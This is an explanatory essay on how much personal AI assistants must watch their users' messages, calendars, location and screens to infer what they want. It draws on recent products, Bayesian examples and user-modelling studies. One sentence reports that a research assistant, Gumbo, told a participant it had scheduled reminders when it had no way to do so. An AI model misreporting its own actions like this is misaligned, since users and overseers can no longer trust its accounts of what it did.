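# How much a personal AI assistant must watch its user to know what the user wants

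## What a personal assistant has to guess, and what it watches

A personal AI assistant, or personal agent, acts for one person through that person's accounts and devices. The user gives it instructions in ordinary language, and it reads mail, checks a calendar, drafts replies, fills in forms or pays for things. Meta, OpenAI, Google and Apple all released or announced assistants of roughly this kind in 2026. People leave much of what they want unsaid, which is a difficulty for these assistants, as it has long been for human secretaries. An assistant can ask about the missing part or infer it from information about the user. Inferring it requires watching the user by reading messages and calendars, tracking location and looking at the screen.

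Computer scientists first asked how much watching is worthwhile in the 1990s, when the worst a system could do after a wrong guess was ring the wrong telephone. The question matters more now that the software can send emails.

### Five words to Sam

Suppose a user on a stalled train dictates to a phone, at 6:40 on a Thursday evening, "tell Sam I'll be late". The user has two contacts named Sam, an old friend and a manager. The assistant can't tell from the request alone which Sam the user means, what the user will be late for, or by how much.

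The user's data can supply most of this. The user and the friend have exchanged a dozen messages since lunch about where to eat, while the manager last wrote on Monday, so the friend is more likely to be the Sam the user means. The calendar lists dinner at 7:00, which explains what the user will be late for and makes the friend even more likely. The phone's location shows that the user is about 45 minutes from the restaurant. With all of this, an assistant could write to tell the friend that the user is running late for dinner and should be there around 7:25.

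The instruction is the user's five words, and the intent is what the user wants done, including any limits the user would set if asked. Here the one limit is that the message should not mention where the train came from, because the user is coming back from a job interview and has told almost nobody about it. An assistant that messaged the right Sam with the right arrival time but added "on my way back from Northfield" would follow the instruction but miss the intent. If it also picked the wrong Sam, the manager would find out that the user had been in Northfield.

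Not much of this watching is necessary. An assistant that knew only which Sam to write to could pass on the user's own words, and Sam would work out the rest. The calendar and the location are worth checking only if the user wanted the fuller message, or if they help to identify the right Sam, as the calendar does here. The assistant could also ask "Which Sam?" instead of watching, which would take a few seconds and interrupt the user. Any benefit from watching should therefore be compared with simply asking.

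The limits are harder to guess than the names and times, because a wish to keep an interview quiet, unlike an appointment, usually leaves no trace in a person's data. When it does leave one, such as a message asking a sister not to tell anyone, the assistant has to read something fairly intimate to find it.

### Streams, context and memory

A data stream is a continuing source of observations about a user, such as location, calendar, messages or screen contents. Standing permission to read every message as it arrives gives the assistant a stream, whereas finding Sam's number takes a single lookup. The stream brings in a great deal that has nothing to do with dinner, including whatever Sam wrote.

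Context is everything the assistant has available about the user's situation beyond the instruction itself. It includes all the streams, the time of day, the conversation so far, and memory, meaning notes or records about the user that an assistant keeps from one session to the next. Memory can require little watching. If the user once replied "no, the other Sam", a note of that correction may well be more useful next time than a month of location history. But memory can also add to the watching by keeping what an assistant read for one errand available for every later one.

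### From office badges to agents

Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, predicted in his 1991 essay "The Computer for the 21st Century" that computers would blend into ordinary rooms and objects until people stopped noticing them. Researchers soon built small parts of this. In an early prototype, the Active Badge system, people wore badges that infrared sensors tracked through a building, so colleagues could check whether somebody was in the office before walking over. In 1994 Bill Schilit and Marvin Theimer first used the term "context-aware" in print, for software that adapts to its location and to the people and things nearby.

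In 1999, Anind Dey and Gregory Abowd defined context as any information that can characterise the situation of an entity, meaning a person, place or object relevant to the interaction between a user and an application. Most later work uses this definition. They singled out location, identity, activity and time, which is roughly the information needed for the message to Sam. The definition is very wide because relevance is its only limit, and a designer often cannot tell what will be relevant until after collecting it.

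Early context-aware systems mostly ran on fixed rules. *Proactive Computing* (Lee, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a phone that silences notifications during a meeting. Lee distinguishes these systems from three other kinds. Reactive systems wait for a request, predictive systems estimate what will happen next, and proactive systems decide whether to act on that estimate before anyone asks. Lee traces the idea of proactive systems to David Tennenhouse's call for systems that "anticipate our needs and take action on our behalf".

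On the stalled train, a reactive assistant waits for the five words. A context-aware one also waits, then uses the calendar and the location to interpret them. A predictive assistant could work out at 6:40, without being asked, that the user cannot reach the restaurant by 7:00. A proactive one would then offer to tell Sam, or tell Sam without asking. Lee considers this last step the central difficulty, because the user may not welcome the intervention even if the prediction is correct.

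Proactive assistance (help that the assistant starts on its own initiative) also requires more watching. An assistant that has been given a request can read the recent messages from two people called Sam and stop there. Without a request, it has to look through a lot of material regularly in case it finds something it can help with. Companies nevertheless see proactive assistance as the way forward. Simo, an OpenAI executive, wrote in *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI* that "most agents still need to be told what to do". Simo's model was the human assistants employed by wealthy people, who know their employers' preferences and anticipate their needs. The comparison seems fair, but those assistants generally read their employers' mail too.

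### What current assistants read and may do

Meta launched its agent, Muse, in the United States on 8 September 2026. Muse can connect to email, calendar, payment, health, shopping and smart-home apps, according to Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails*. The technology news site SiliconANGLE pointed out that this is far more than Facebook or Instagram has access to.

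According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), users choose which apps to connect and how much access each connection gives, so a user can let Muse read mail but not send it. Muse keeps working after the user closes the app, and it uses what it remembers without being asked. In Meta's example, an agent turns a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list and suggests a menu for a dinner party. Before sending the invitations, it recalls the dietary restrictions of the guests, who presumably never connected any apps to Muse themselves.

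Accounts differ a little on how freely Muse acts. Fox Business reported that it can send emails autonomously, but according to Meta's own page, it checks with the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. A separate program called Sentinel has to approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Meta's description is more specific and probably the better guide to the design, though *Meta's new AI can read your emails, spend your money* (Lacsina, 2026) relayed a Reuters report of privacy failures during internal testing.

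OpenAI followed on 29 September with dots, which its *Introducing dots* calls "always-on agents". Each dot has its own computer in the cloud. It can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026), and users can also give it access to their laptops. It starts with context about the user from ChatGPT's memory, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*.

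In *OpenAI’s Dots*, a first-hand review, Voorhees (2026) found that a new dot could reach little beyond its own machine and the tools he had allowed, and that it asked for more access as his tasks required it. He thought the pacing was very well done and grew comfortable with letting the dot do more. Asking in steps is arguably the right way to get permission, since each request comes with a reason, but it also means that the user never decides on all the access at once.

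Between conversations, a dot can review connected apps and run scheduled checks, according to Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*. TechSpot reports that the tools for this unrequested research are read-only, so the dot cannot use them to send messages, change anything in a connected app or control a browser. Any follow-up action goes through a separate check, and purchases need the user's approval. In effect, OpenAI lets the dot watch fairly freely but supervises its actions. This protects the user from a rash email but does not reduce what the dot reads.

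OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives an example of how much reading that can involve. A dot notices, without being asked, that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, looks up the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. To catch the price drop, the dot needs some record of the purchase and a reason to keep checking prices for weeks after the user has stopped thinking about it. The announcement, dated 2 December 2026, extended dots to the cheaper ChatGPT Plus subscription worldwide. The same day, Ortiz (2026) reported in *Dots opens up* that dots could now sign in to websites through a password manager, and that Plus users in the United States were getting a feature for completing purchases inside ChatGPT with their approval.

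Google's Personal Intelligence, introduced as a test version in January 2026, does less but reads a good deal. Venkatachary (2026), in *Building Personal Intelligence*, describes how Google's Gemini models use Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube history, Search history and past chats to tailor an answer. When a user asks for restaurants near the hotel on an upcoming trip, Gemini searches recent email for the booking and older email for places where the user has eaten before. The connections are off by default. Gemini gives advice, such as an itinerary or a set of tyres that fits the user's car, so a bad guess normally only irritates the user. In the longer term, Venkatachary wants personal information to serve as "a continuous stream of context to inform every interaction" and as a foundation for agents.

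Apple showed its new Siri in June 2026 and planned to release it in the autumn. *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence* (Sullivan, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a presenter asked for help with a World Cup watch party. Siri looked up the match schedule, searched old messages for a mention of coconut cookies, drafted an invitation with the recipe, and prepared to send it to a group chat. To do this, Siri needs access to the user's mail, photos, messages and calendar, and to whatever is on the screen. Apple processes the harder requests on servers that it says retain nothing.

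| Assistant | What it can read | What it can do | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse (Meta) | Email, calendar, payment, health, shopping and smart-home apps that the user connects; its own memory | Book travel, fill in forms, negotiate; send email and buy things after checking with the user | Meta, Fox Business |
| Dots (OpenAI) | Connected apps, ChatGPT memory, the user's computer if the user allows it | Research unprompted with read-only tools; carry out tasks in apps after separate checks; buy things with approval | OpenAI, TechSpot, Voorhees |
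| Personal Intelligence (Google) | Gmail, Photos, YouTube, Search, past chats | Give tailored answers and plans | Venkatachary |
| Siri (Apple) | Mail, photos, messages, calendar, the screen | Take actions inside apps, such as preparing an invitation | Sullivan |

These lists cover most of what an assistant would need for the message to Sam. Siri has the messages and the calendar. ChatGPT can read an iPhone user's calendar, mail and contacts through a link to Apple's iCloud, and can also send mail and change appointments, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Work Agent and New GPT-5.6 Models* (2026). The exception is live location, which neither Meta's announcement nor Venkatachary's paper lists as a source. But a mailbox with hotel bookings, flight times and restaurant reservations reveals much of where a person is and will be, so a user who refuses to share one stream may still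 share a good part of it through another.

Some of what these systems read also remains in use after the task is done. Venkatachary states that Google trains on prompts and responses, and on the summaries, excerpts and inferences used to answer the prompts, but not directly on a user's inbox or photo library. Meta lets people opt out of having their interactions with Muse used for training, and says it keeps their conversations away from its advertising systems.

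### Accuracy and harm

Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes the commercial question as whether ordinary consumers will give an agent more and more of their personal data, and whether Muse can be useful enough to justify the risk. The companies' answer relies heavily on how well the assistant understands its user. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) begins with a section headed "A model built to understand what you mean", before anything on security or sign-ins. The order suggests that an assistant is safer when it understands its user better.

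That may be right, but it combines two claims. The first is that more watching makes the guess about intent more accurate. Researchers can test this with an ablation, in which they remove one data stream and count how many more guesses go wrong. The second is that the added accuracy prevents harmful autonomous errors, meaning unwanted actions that an assistant takes without the user checking them first and that harm the user or someone else.

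In the train example, location improves the estimate of the arrival time, but an estimate that is ten minutes out harms nobody. Sending the message to the manager could do real damage, and the assistant can prevent that by checking recent messages or asking the user. Location does little to prevent that error, and it could also lead the assistant to mention Northfield in the text. How much does each kind of watching improve accuracy, and does it reduce the errors that hurt people?

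## How observations become a guess about intent

One standard way to turn observations into a guess is Bayes' rule, a formula for revising probabilities when new evidence arrives. The assistant starts with a probability for each thing the user might mean. After each observation, it shifts probability towards the meanings under which that observation was more likely.

### Which Sam, in numbers

On a different day, at 8:40 on a weekday morning, the user gives the same instruction, "tell Sam I'll be late". The two Sams are still an old friend and a manager. All the numbers here are invented for illustration.

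The user's message history suggests that about seven in ten messages to a Sam go to the friend, so the starting probabilities, or priors, are 0.7 for the friend and 0.3 for the manager. The assistant then finds a calendar entry for a meeting with the manager in 20 minutes. The chance of finding such a meeting, called the likelihood, is 0.6 if the user means the manager, because people mostly send this message to whoever is about to wait for them. It is 0.05 if the user means the friend, because the meeting would then be a coincidence.

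Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for the manager and 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035 for the friend. Dividing each product by their sum makes the two probabilities add up to one and gives the manager a probability of 0.84.

Next, the assistant learns that the phone is 40 minutes from the office. That distance has a probability of 0.8 if the user is writing to the manager, because someone about to be late is probably far away, and 0.4 if the user is writing to the friend, because the user could then be anywhere. The same calculation as before raises the probability that the message is for the manager to 0.91.

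| Observation | Likelihood if the user means the manager | Likelihood if the user means the friend | Probability of the manager afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message history | (prior) | (prior) | 0.30 |
| Meeting with the manager in 20 minutes | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.84 |
| Phone 40 minutes from the office | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.91 |

Only the ratio of the two likelihoods matters. It is 12 for the calendar and 2 for the location, so the calendar reverses the guess and the location makes it more certain. With the location but no calendar, the manager's probability would have reached only 0.46, and the assistant would still have picked the friend. Even with both, about one message in eleven would go to the wrong person, and whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a misdirected message would do.

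Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that the observations are independent once the intent is fixed. This means that if the assistant already knew whom the user meant, the meeting would give no further clue to where the phone was. The assumption is false here, since a person with a nine o'clock meeting at the office is more likely than usual to be near it at 8:40. In this case it probably makes the assistant too cautious. Double counting is more dangerous. Suppose the assistant also reads the email invitation to the same meeting and treats it as new evidence, again with likelihoods of 0.6 and 0.05. It now gives the manager a probability of 0.98 before checking the location, although it has learned only one fact. Mail, calendar and messages often record the same event, so an assistant with more data streams has more chances to make this mistake.

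The calculation also divides all the probability between the two people on the assistant's list. If the user means a third Sam, a plumber whose number is on a scrap of paper, no amount of evidence about the other two will reveal it. The assistant can miss limits on what the user wants in the same way, since nothing in the table would lead it to consider that the user might want the message to leave out the train.

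### Probabilities set by hand

*The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes an early Microsoft prototype that watched people use the Excel spreadsheet and estimated which of about 40 kinds of problem they needed help with. The prototype fed menu visits, selections, pauses and the words of any help query into a Bayesian network, which is a map of what influences what, with probabilities attached. Experts supplied the probabilities. A pause after a burst of activity raised the estimated chance that the user would welcome help, but the network also allowed for a distraction in the room.

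Older evidence counted for less. The experts set how long an observation kept its full weight and how quickly the weight then fell. They sometimes expressed this decay as a half-life measured in the user's later actions. The team assumed that the rates of decay were independent of one another given the user's goal, a simplification much like the one in the example of the two Sams.

The team had also tested how well people could infer what users wanted. Excel users worked through a set of tasks while experts in another room, who didn't know what the tasks were, watched their screens and typed advice that the users believed came from an experimental help system. The experts could work out what people were trying to do, but they were typically unsure, and sometimes understood only after being confused at first. When their advice was bad, users still took it seriously and began trying the features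 it mentioned, which the experts read as a sign that they had guessed right. Any assistant that acts on its guesses could make the same mistake, since some of what it observes afterwards is the user's response to its own suggestions.

This research led to the Office Assistant in Microsoft Office 97, which covered thousands of goals but ignored much of the evidence. It kept no lasting profile of the user, considered only the latest few actions, and did not combine the words of a query with the user's recent actions. Horvitz and colleagues noted that software can ask people about their goals, though their prototype only watched users and waited for queries.

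### The General User Model

An expert can list 40 things that go wrong in Excel, but not everything a person might want from a phone. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) uses language models in place of the expert. (Horvitz also worked on Lumière.) Its General User Model, or GUM, is a growing collection of plain-English statements about one person, each with a confidence score. The first author's GUM included the statement, with a confidence of 0.5, that the author was struggling with the paper's technical evaluation.

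When the user types or clicks, the software takes a screenshot, and a model that can read images transcribes it and describes what the user did. The software can also take in notifications and emails as text.

An audit then decides whether to keep the observation. The system looks up what it has already inferred about the user's attitude to privacy, and a language model answers a fixed set of questions, such as what type of data this is, whom it concerns and who would receive it. The questions come from contextual integrity, the theory that information should flow according to the norms of the setting it came from. If a professor types in a bank password, and the GUM has only recorded the professor discussing money with a spouse, the audit should block that observation. The audit doesn't limit what the system reads, because a model has already transcribed the screen by this point.

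Next, a language model proposes statements, writing out its reasoning before each one. After the statement, it writes a confidence score from 1 to 10 and a decay score for how soon the statement will go stale. If a wedding invitation is on the screen, the statement that the user is invited to a wedding gets full confidence, while the statement that the user needs to buy or rent a suit gets 0.4. Shaikh and colleagues could have computed confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to its own words, but found those less well calibrated than the scores it writes, meaning they matched the share of correct guesses less closely.

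To connect a new statement with older ones, the system retrieves statements that share words with it, avoiding any that are too alike, and a language model labels each as identical, similar or unrelated. Older statements count for less here as well. The system multiplies a statement's relevance by exp(−2 × decay score × age in days), so after one day a statement keeps 82% of its relevance if its decay score is 0.1 but only 17% if the score is 0.9. (One passage in the paper runs the scale the other way and gives the slow-fading fact that the author is a PhD student a score of 1.0.)

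The last step is revision, in which a language model rewrites old statements in light of new ones. In the paper's example, an old statement in the GUM is that the user periodically looks at ice cream recipes while writing, and a new one is that the user sent ice cream recipes to a colleague during a meeting. Each has a confidence of 6 out of 10. The language model merges them into the statement that ice cream recipes regularly distract the user, with a confidence of 10.

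Bayes' rule would raise confidence more slowly. If each of two independent observations would alone raise a probability from 0.5 to 0.6, the two together raise it to only 0.69. Shaikh and colleagues call the language model's reasoning only loosely Bayesian. The scores aren't calculated from a formula, so only a test on real people can show whether they are meaningful.

### Eighteen inboxes and five screens

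Shaikh and colleagues recruited 18 people, mostly from a university. Each exported the last 200 emails from their main Gmail inbox, and the system processed them in order. The participants judged 30 statements about themselves as true or false. Ten came from the full GUM, ten from a version without the retrieval step, and ten from a version with neither retrieval nor revision, so that last version wrote each statement from a single email.

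| Version | Statements judged correct | Brier score (lower is better) | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full GUM | 76% | 0.17 | 62% |
| No retrieval | 73% | 0.36 | 46% |
| No retrieval or revision | 74% | no confidence scores | 42% |

Participants judged 76% of the full system's statements correct, including all of those with the highest confidence. The Brier score in the table is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0. A system that answered 0.5 every time would score 0.25, and one that attached 0.76 to every statement, without distinguishing true from false, would score about 0.18. The full system scored 0.17, only slightly better than the second. Most of the GUM's error came from underconfidence, which Shaikh and colleagues prefer to overconfidence.

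Accuracy hardly differed between the versions. The one that worked from one email at a time was right 74% of the time, and the gap between it and the full system is well within the noise. Connecting the emails did produce statements that people preferred and more informative confidence scores.

Some of the statements that participants judged were also easy to get right, as Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge. One was that the person knew investments can lose money. The 76% is therefore weak evidence of how often a GUM would pick the right Sam.

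The researchers asked participants to skip any statement that violated their privacy preferences, and they skipped 7 of the full system's 180. One person, who had skipped two, was surprised to find friends mentioned by name. Another, who had skipped three, described a statement based on a phishing email. The GUM had inferred, with fairly high confidence, that the participant was interested in the scam's subject. This error came from the assumption, which usually works, that the mail in someone's inbox reflects what they care about.

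In a second trial, five people ran the system on their own computers for five days. It captured their screens, and an assistant called Gumbo made suggestions based on the resulting GUM. Participants judged 79% of the statements correct, but the Brier score was 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 a system would get by answering 0.5 every time. Shaikh and colleagues nevertheless call the system calibrated and again attribute the error to underconfidence. Screens show much more of a person than an inbox does, but the confidence scores were less useful in this trial. This is a real weakness if an assistant relies on those scores to decide whether to ask the user. The trial was too small to be conclusive, and all five participants were acquaintances of the researchers or acquaintances of acquaintances.

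Some of the guesses about intent were impressive. One participant received a plan for moving house that accounted for the budget, the roommate, the move-in date and the participant's worries about the move, although half the conversation with the roommate was not in English. The GUM had recorded that another participant enjoyed planning trips, so Gumbo offered a few ideas for the honeymoon and left the planning to the participant. This limit is similar to the one the user on the stalled train had, and here the system inferred it from watching. Participants rated a quarter of the suggestions as strong or excellent. Some of the poorer ones proposed things the user had already done, and Gumbo told one participant that it had scheduled reminders when it had no way to do so.

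The system also missed whatever people did on their phones. Such gaps in coverage may not explain all the remaining errors, and an assistant with more data streams might still not know what its user wants. Shaikh and colleagues seem more optimistic, writing that a GUM becomes more precise as it receives more observations.

### Intent that nobody can sense

Some social scientists and computer scientists have long doubted this. Suchman (1985), in *Plans and Situated Actions*, a thesis published as a book in 1987, compared two views of how people act. In the first, which she attributed to cognitive science, people carry out plans, so understanding someone means recognising their plan. In the second, which she favoured, people work out what to do as circumstances arise and draw on plans only as rough sketches.

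Suchman filmed first-time users of a photocopier with a help system designed to track their progress. The system treated their menu choices as a statement of intent and inferred the rest from its sensors. For example, it took a closed cover to mean that a document was on the glass. One pair found that their copies had pages in the wrong order and started again. The system could not read the pages, so it could not detect that the first attempt had failed.

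A better sensor would have caught the page order, so the photocopier example is weak evidence on its own. Suchman's stronger claim was that even people never definitively establish what somebody intends. They manage because they can notice and correct misunderstandings as they go. She drew on an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, in which students asked a counsellor yes-or-no questions about their personal problems and received random answers. The students found sensible advice in the answers. When two answers clashed, some decided that the counsellor had learned more in between. An observer good at finding patterns can therefore build a convincing account of an intent that never existed. A language model that writes out its reasoning before each statement may well make the same mistake.

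In 2001 the computer scientist Saul Greenberg argued that situations can look alike from outside even when the people in them are trying to do very different things, so software designers often cannot list the possible situations in advance or say which observations would identify them. Bellotti and Edwards argued in *Intelligibility and Accountability* that the right action may depend on things a system cannot reliably sense or infer, and that the user must then decide.

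Dourish (2004), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About Context*, rejected four assumptions he found behind definitions of context such as Dey and Abowd's: that context is information software can store, that designers can settle in advance what belongs to it, that what belongs to it stays the same from one occasion to the next, and that it is separate from the activity that takes place within it. He argued that people make things relevant as they deal with each other. For example, the place where two people discuss a book is background until one of them says it is too public and they should move, and then the place becomes the topic of their conversation.

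GUM partly overcomes this objection. Its statements have no fixed categories, and it retrieves whichever ones seem relevant at the moment, so nobody has to decide beforehand what counts as context. Dourish's last point is harder to answer. On the stalled train, the user may have no view about mentioning Northfield until they see it in a draft. Until then, the user has no wish for a sensor to detect, and seeing the draft helps form one. The argument is weaker for the choice of Sam, because the user had a particular Sam in mind before speaking and the assistant only has to find out which one.

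### The same behaviour from different wishes

Even for wishes that people already have, there is a formal reason to doubt that watching is enough to identify them. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) imagined an observer who already knows exactly what a person would do in every possible situation, so more watching would add nothing. They asked whether this observer could work out what the person wants.

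An observer can model a person as two hidden parts. The reward function, R, represents what the person wants by giving a value to each action in each situation. The planner, p, turns those wants into behaviour, and it contains all the person's skill, bias and confusion. The observer knows the behaviour, π, and has to find a pair for which p(R) = π. But for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, so behaviour alone can't identify what the person wants.

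A user who arrives 20 minutes late for dinner every Thursday may want to be punctual but always underestimate the journey, or may like to arrive late and plan the journey accurately. Both explanations fit every Thursday on record, so the record doesn't show whether the user would welcome a reminder to leave earlier or find it nagging.

Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour is not enough to identify what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and found that some of the simplest explanations are useless. In one, the person wants nothing and just behaves as observed. In another, the person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and so never makes a mistake. A third explanation, in which the person wants the opposite of everything they seem to want and always chooses badly,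 fits the same behaviour and is about as simple as the sensible one. The sensible explanation probably needs a longer program than the first two because it has to record the particular ways in which people go wrong, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim without proving it.

An observer therefore needs assumptions about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and behaviour alone cannot supply them. In the example of the two Sams, the likelihoods of 0.6 and 0.05 rested on the assumption that people usually warn whoever is about to wait for them. An assistant could have estimated those numbers from old messages instead, but it would then have had to assume that the user meant to send those messages to the people who received them.

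The theorem also applies when the assistant asks the user a question. An answer to "Which Sam?" is also behaviour, and it helps only if people generally answer such questions truthfully. That assumption is far safer than most of those needed to infer what someone wants from their location history. The theorem also allows for any want, including absurd ones, so it is much less of a problem for an assistant choosing between two contacts than for one trying to learn a person's values from scratch.

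### What a language model knows about people beforehand

People face the same problem, yet they judge each other's wishes fairly well. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. A language model has presumably absorbed many of these assumptions from its training text, since people constantly explain one another's behaviour in writing. If so, an assistant built on a language model starts with many of the assumptions that, under the theorem, observation alone cannot supply.

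The email study offers some support. The ablated version that wrote each statement from a single message, with no record of the person, was about as accurate as the full system. Most of its accuracy presumably came from what the model already knew about the kind of people who get such emails.

In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) deliberately relied on this sort of knowledge. They had language models play 1,000 invented people, drawn from a pool that matched census data, through a week of daily activities with an assistant. They then trained an assistant on the characters' preferences, such as when it may interrupt or whether it should ask before spending more than $50. This training required no logs from real users. The assistant then adapted to each real user through simple feedback, on the user's own device. In a study with 34 people, participants more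 often preferred its personalised responses and reported more trust and comfort as it adapted over several sessions, so the general training was a useful start but left room for improvement. Xuan and colleagues also warn that simulated behaviour depends on the model, the prompts and how researchers construct the characters.

General knowledge may be most useful for inferring wishes that watching does least to reveal, such as the wish to keep the job interview quiet. Most people know that employees hide interviews from their managers, and a language model's training text very likely includes this too. The model would still have to find out that there had been an interview. Cruder knowledge, that people dislike an assistant volunteering where they have been, would have kept Northfield out of the message without any watching.

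But such knowledge describes people in general, and individuals differ. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and other work in which people's accounts of their own values changed with the order of the questions. A model's assumptions will suit some users better than others, and personal observation probably adds the most for users they suit badly. General knowledge also lacks details about the individual user. It may include the fact that people warn whoever is waiting for them, but identifying that person requires checking this user's calendar or asking the user.

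## How much accuracy each kind of monitoring adds

Checking the user's calendar should improve the guess about Sam, but it is hard to predict by how much, or whether adding location and a month of old messages would improve it further. An ablation, which removes one input at a time, can measure this for one assistant and one task.

An extra kind of monitoring sometimes adds no accuracy, as in the example of the two Sams, which uses invented numbers. Here the meeting with the manager and the distance from the office are yes-or-no facts, and the assistant always picks the likelier Sam. It is right 70% of the time with the message history alone and 84.5% of the time with the calendar added. Adding location leaves accuracy at exactly 84.5%, because location is never strong enough evidence to change which Sam is likelier. Location does give the assistant a better idea of how sure to be, which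 helps it decide whether to ask, but an assistant that never asks sends the same messages to the same people with or without it.

### Simple sensors and regular habits

In *Predicting Human Interruptibility with Sensors* (2005), Fogarty, Hudson and colleagues studied an easier guess, which is how interruptible someone is. They recorded about 600 hours of sound and video in the offices of four people, who rated their own interruptibility at intervals from one to five. The researchers then went through the recordings by hand and noted what cheap sensors would have picked up, such as talking, phone calls and typing.

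About a third of the reports were at the least interruptible end of the scale, so always guessing otherwise would have been right about 68% of the time. People who watched clips of the recordings, with full sound and pictures, were right about 77% of the time. Statistical models that used only a few crude signals from the simulated sensors reached around 80%. The most useful signal was whether anyone was talking, which a microphone can detect without storing any of the conversation. The study covered only four office workers, though, and whether someone is busy is much easier to guess than what they want.

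*Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility* (Song, Qu and colleagues, 2010) estimates how far additional monitoring could improve predictions of location. It used three months of records from about 50,000 mobile phone users, which showed the nearest phone mast whenever someone used their phone. For each person, it estimated the entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain the next location is to somebody who knows all the earlier ones. The entropy was typically about 0.8 bits, equivalent to choosing between 2^0.8, or about 1.7, equally likely places. If people had moved at random among the places they visited, it would have been about 6 bits, or 64 places.

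A result from information theory called Fano's inequality turns entropy into a ceiling on accuracy. If a person visits N places and the best possible method guesses the next one correctly with probability Π, then

S ≤ H(Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1),

where H(Π) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether the guess is right. With S = 0.8 and N = 64, Π can be at most about 0.93, which was also the average ceiling across the whole group. It varied surprisingly little between people who travelled far and people who stayed near home.

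The 93% is an upper limit, and actual methods may fall well short of it. Much of it comes from people staying in the same place from one hour to the next. But if habits are this regular, an assistant that has watched someone for a few months can often guess where they are without checking, so live location adds the most on unusual days, such as when a train stalls.

### Time, place and past requests

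Researchers have recently tested how well language models predict what a person wants to do. For *FingerTip 20K*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) paid 95 people in mainland China to record some of their phone use for a month. Before starting a task on their phones, participants could open a recording app, describe their intent in one sentence and pick a type of location, such as home, office or shopping mall. The app then captured the screens while they carried out the task. Participants recorded 21,437 episodes across 506 apps.

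The researchers gave language models the user's profile (age, sex, occupation and similar facts), the time, the type of location and up to 20 of the user's recent intents, and asked them to predict the next intent before the user had opened anything. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, predicted 7.2% of intents correctly, as judged by another language model. It scored 6.5% without the profile, 6.1% without the type of location and 4.1% without the time. Twenty people who were not participants tried 400 of the cases and got 30.3% right.

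The test set had 1,000 cases, so the profile accounted for 7 correct predictions, the type of location for 11 and the time for 31. Only the time made a difference clearly larger than chance would produce. The time alone reveals nothing about the user, but it probably helps mainly in combination with a record of what the user did at that hour on other days.

That record of the user's 20 recent intents was more useful than any other input. In a separate comparison, GPT-4.1 was right in 9.9% of cases when it had both the intents and the first three screenshots of what the user was doing. Its accuracy fell to 7.2% without the screenshots and to 4.3% without the intents, even though the first screenshot usually shows which app the user has opened.

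Training made a bigger difference than any input. A small open model, Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, scored 3.1% as released and 26.0% after Yang and colleagues trained it on 16,000 of the recorded episodes, with the same kinds of input. Some of this improvement must come from having seen the test users' own earlier behaviour. To test this, the team trained another version without any data from three of the users. It was right in 15.1% of those users' cases, compared with 19.9% on the full test set. The comparison is rough because it covers only three users, but much of the benefit seems to come from learning how people in general use their phones.

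*MISApp* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested location on an easier task, predicting which app a person will open next. The data covered 1,000 people and about 2,000 apps over a week in April 2016, and included the phone mast for each event. The model used the last eight apps, the hour and the kind of area around the mast, inferred from nearby shops, hotels and other facilities. Its first guess was right 54.52% of the time, compared with 18.41% for always guessing the most frequently used app.

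Removing location lowered the score to 53.56%, and removing the hour lowered it to 53.23%. Both losses are small, about one point, but they are probably real because they are larger than the variation between training runs. Location helped only when the team sorted the masts into eight broad kinds of place. Five other ways of feeding in the same location data, including the identity of the individual mast, scored between 53.07% and 53.71%, about the same as using no location.

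The model keeps no user profiles, and it did just as well on people who were not in its training data, scoring 54.64%. For this task, the last few minutes of behaviour seem to be nearly all that matters. Looking further back within the session helped only a little. The model scored 53.39% with the last five apps, 54.52% with eight and 54.10% with nine.

Both studies used the kind of place a person was in rather than precise coordinates, so they can't show how much exact location helps with something like the arrival time in the message to Sam, which depends on distance.

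### Knowing who the user is

The largest effect of any single input comes from a test of how well an assistant decides whether to offer help. *ContextAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for smart glasses and earphones. It turns what the user sees and hears into text and combines this with phone notifications and a persona, a short description of the user's identity, preferences and past behaviour. It then scores the need for help from 1 to 5 and offers help at 3 or above. For example, it volunteers information about the food when a health-conscious user is choosing a meal in a restaurant.

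With Qwen2.5-7B as the underlying model, the assistant correctly decided whether to step in in 89.4% of cases. When the researchers removed the persona from both training and testing, accuracy fell to 77.5%. Unwanted offers rose from 9.1% to 14.6% of all cases, and missed chances to help rose from 1.3% to 7.8%. The assistant also got worse at choosing tools. With two other models, accuracy dropped by 7 and 9 points.

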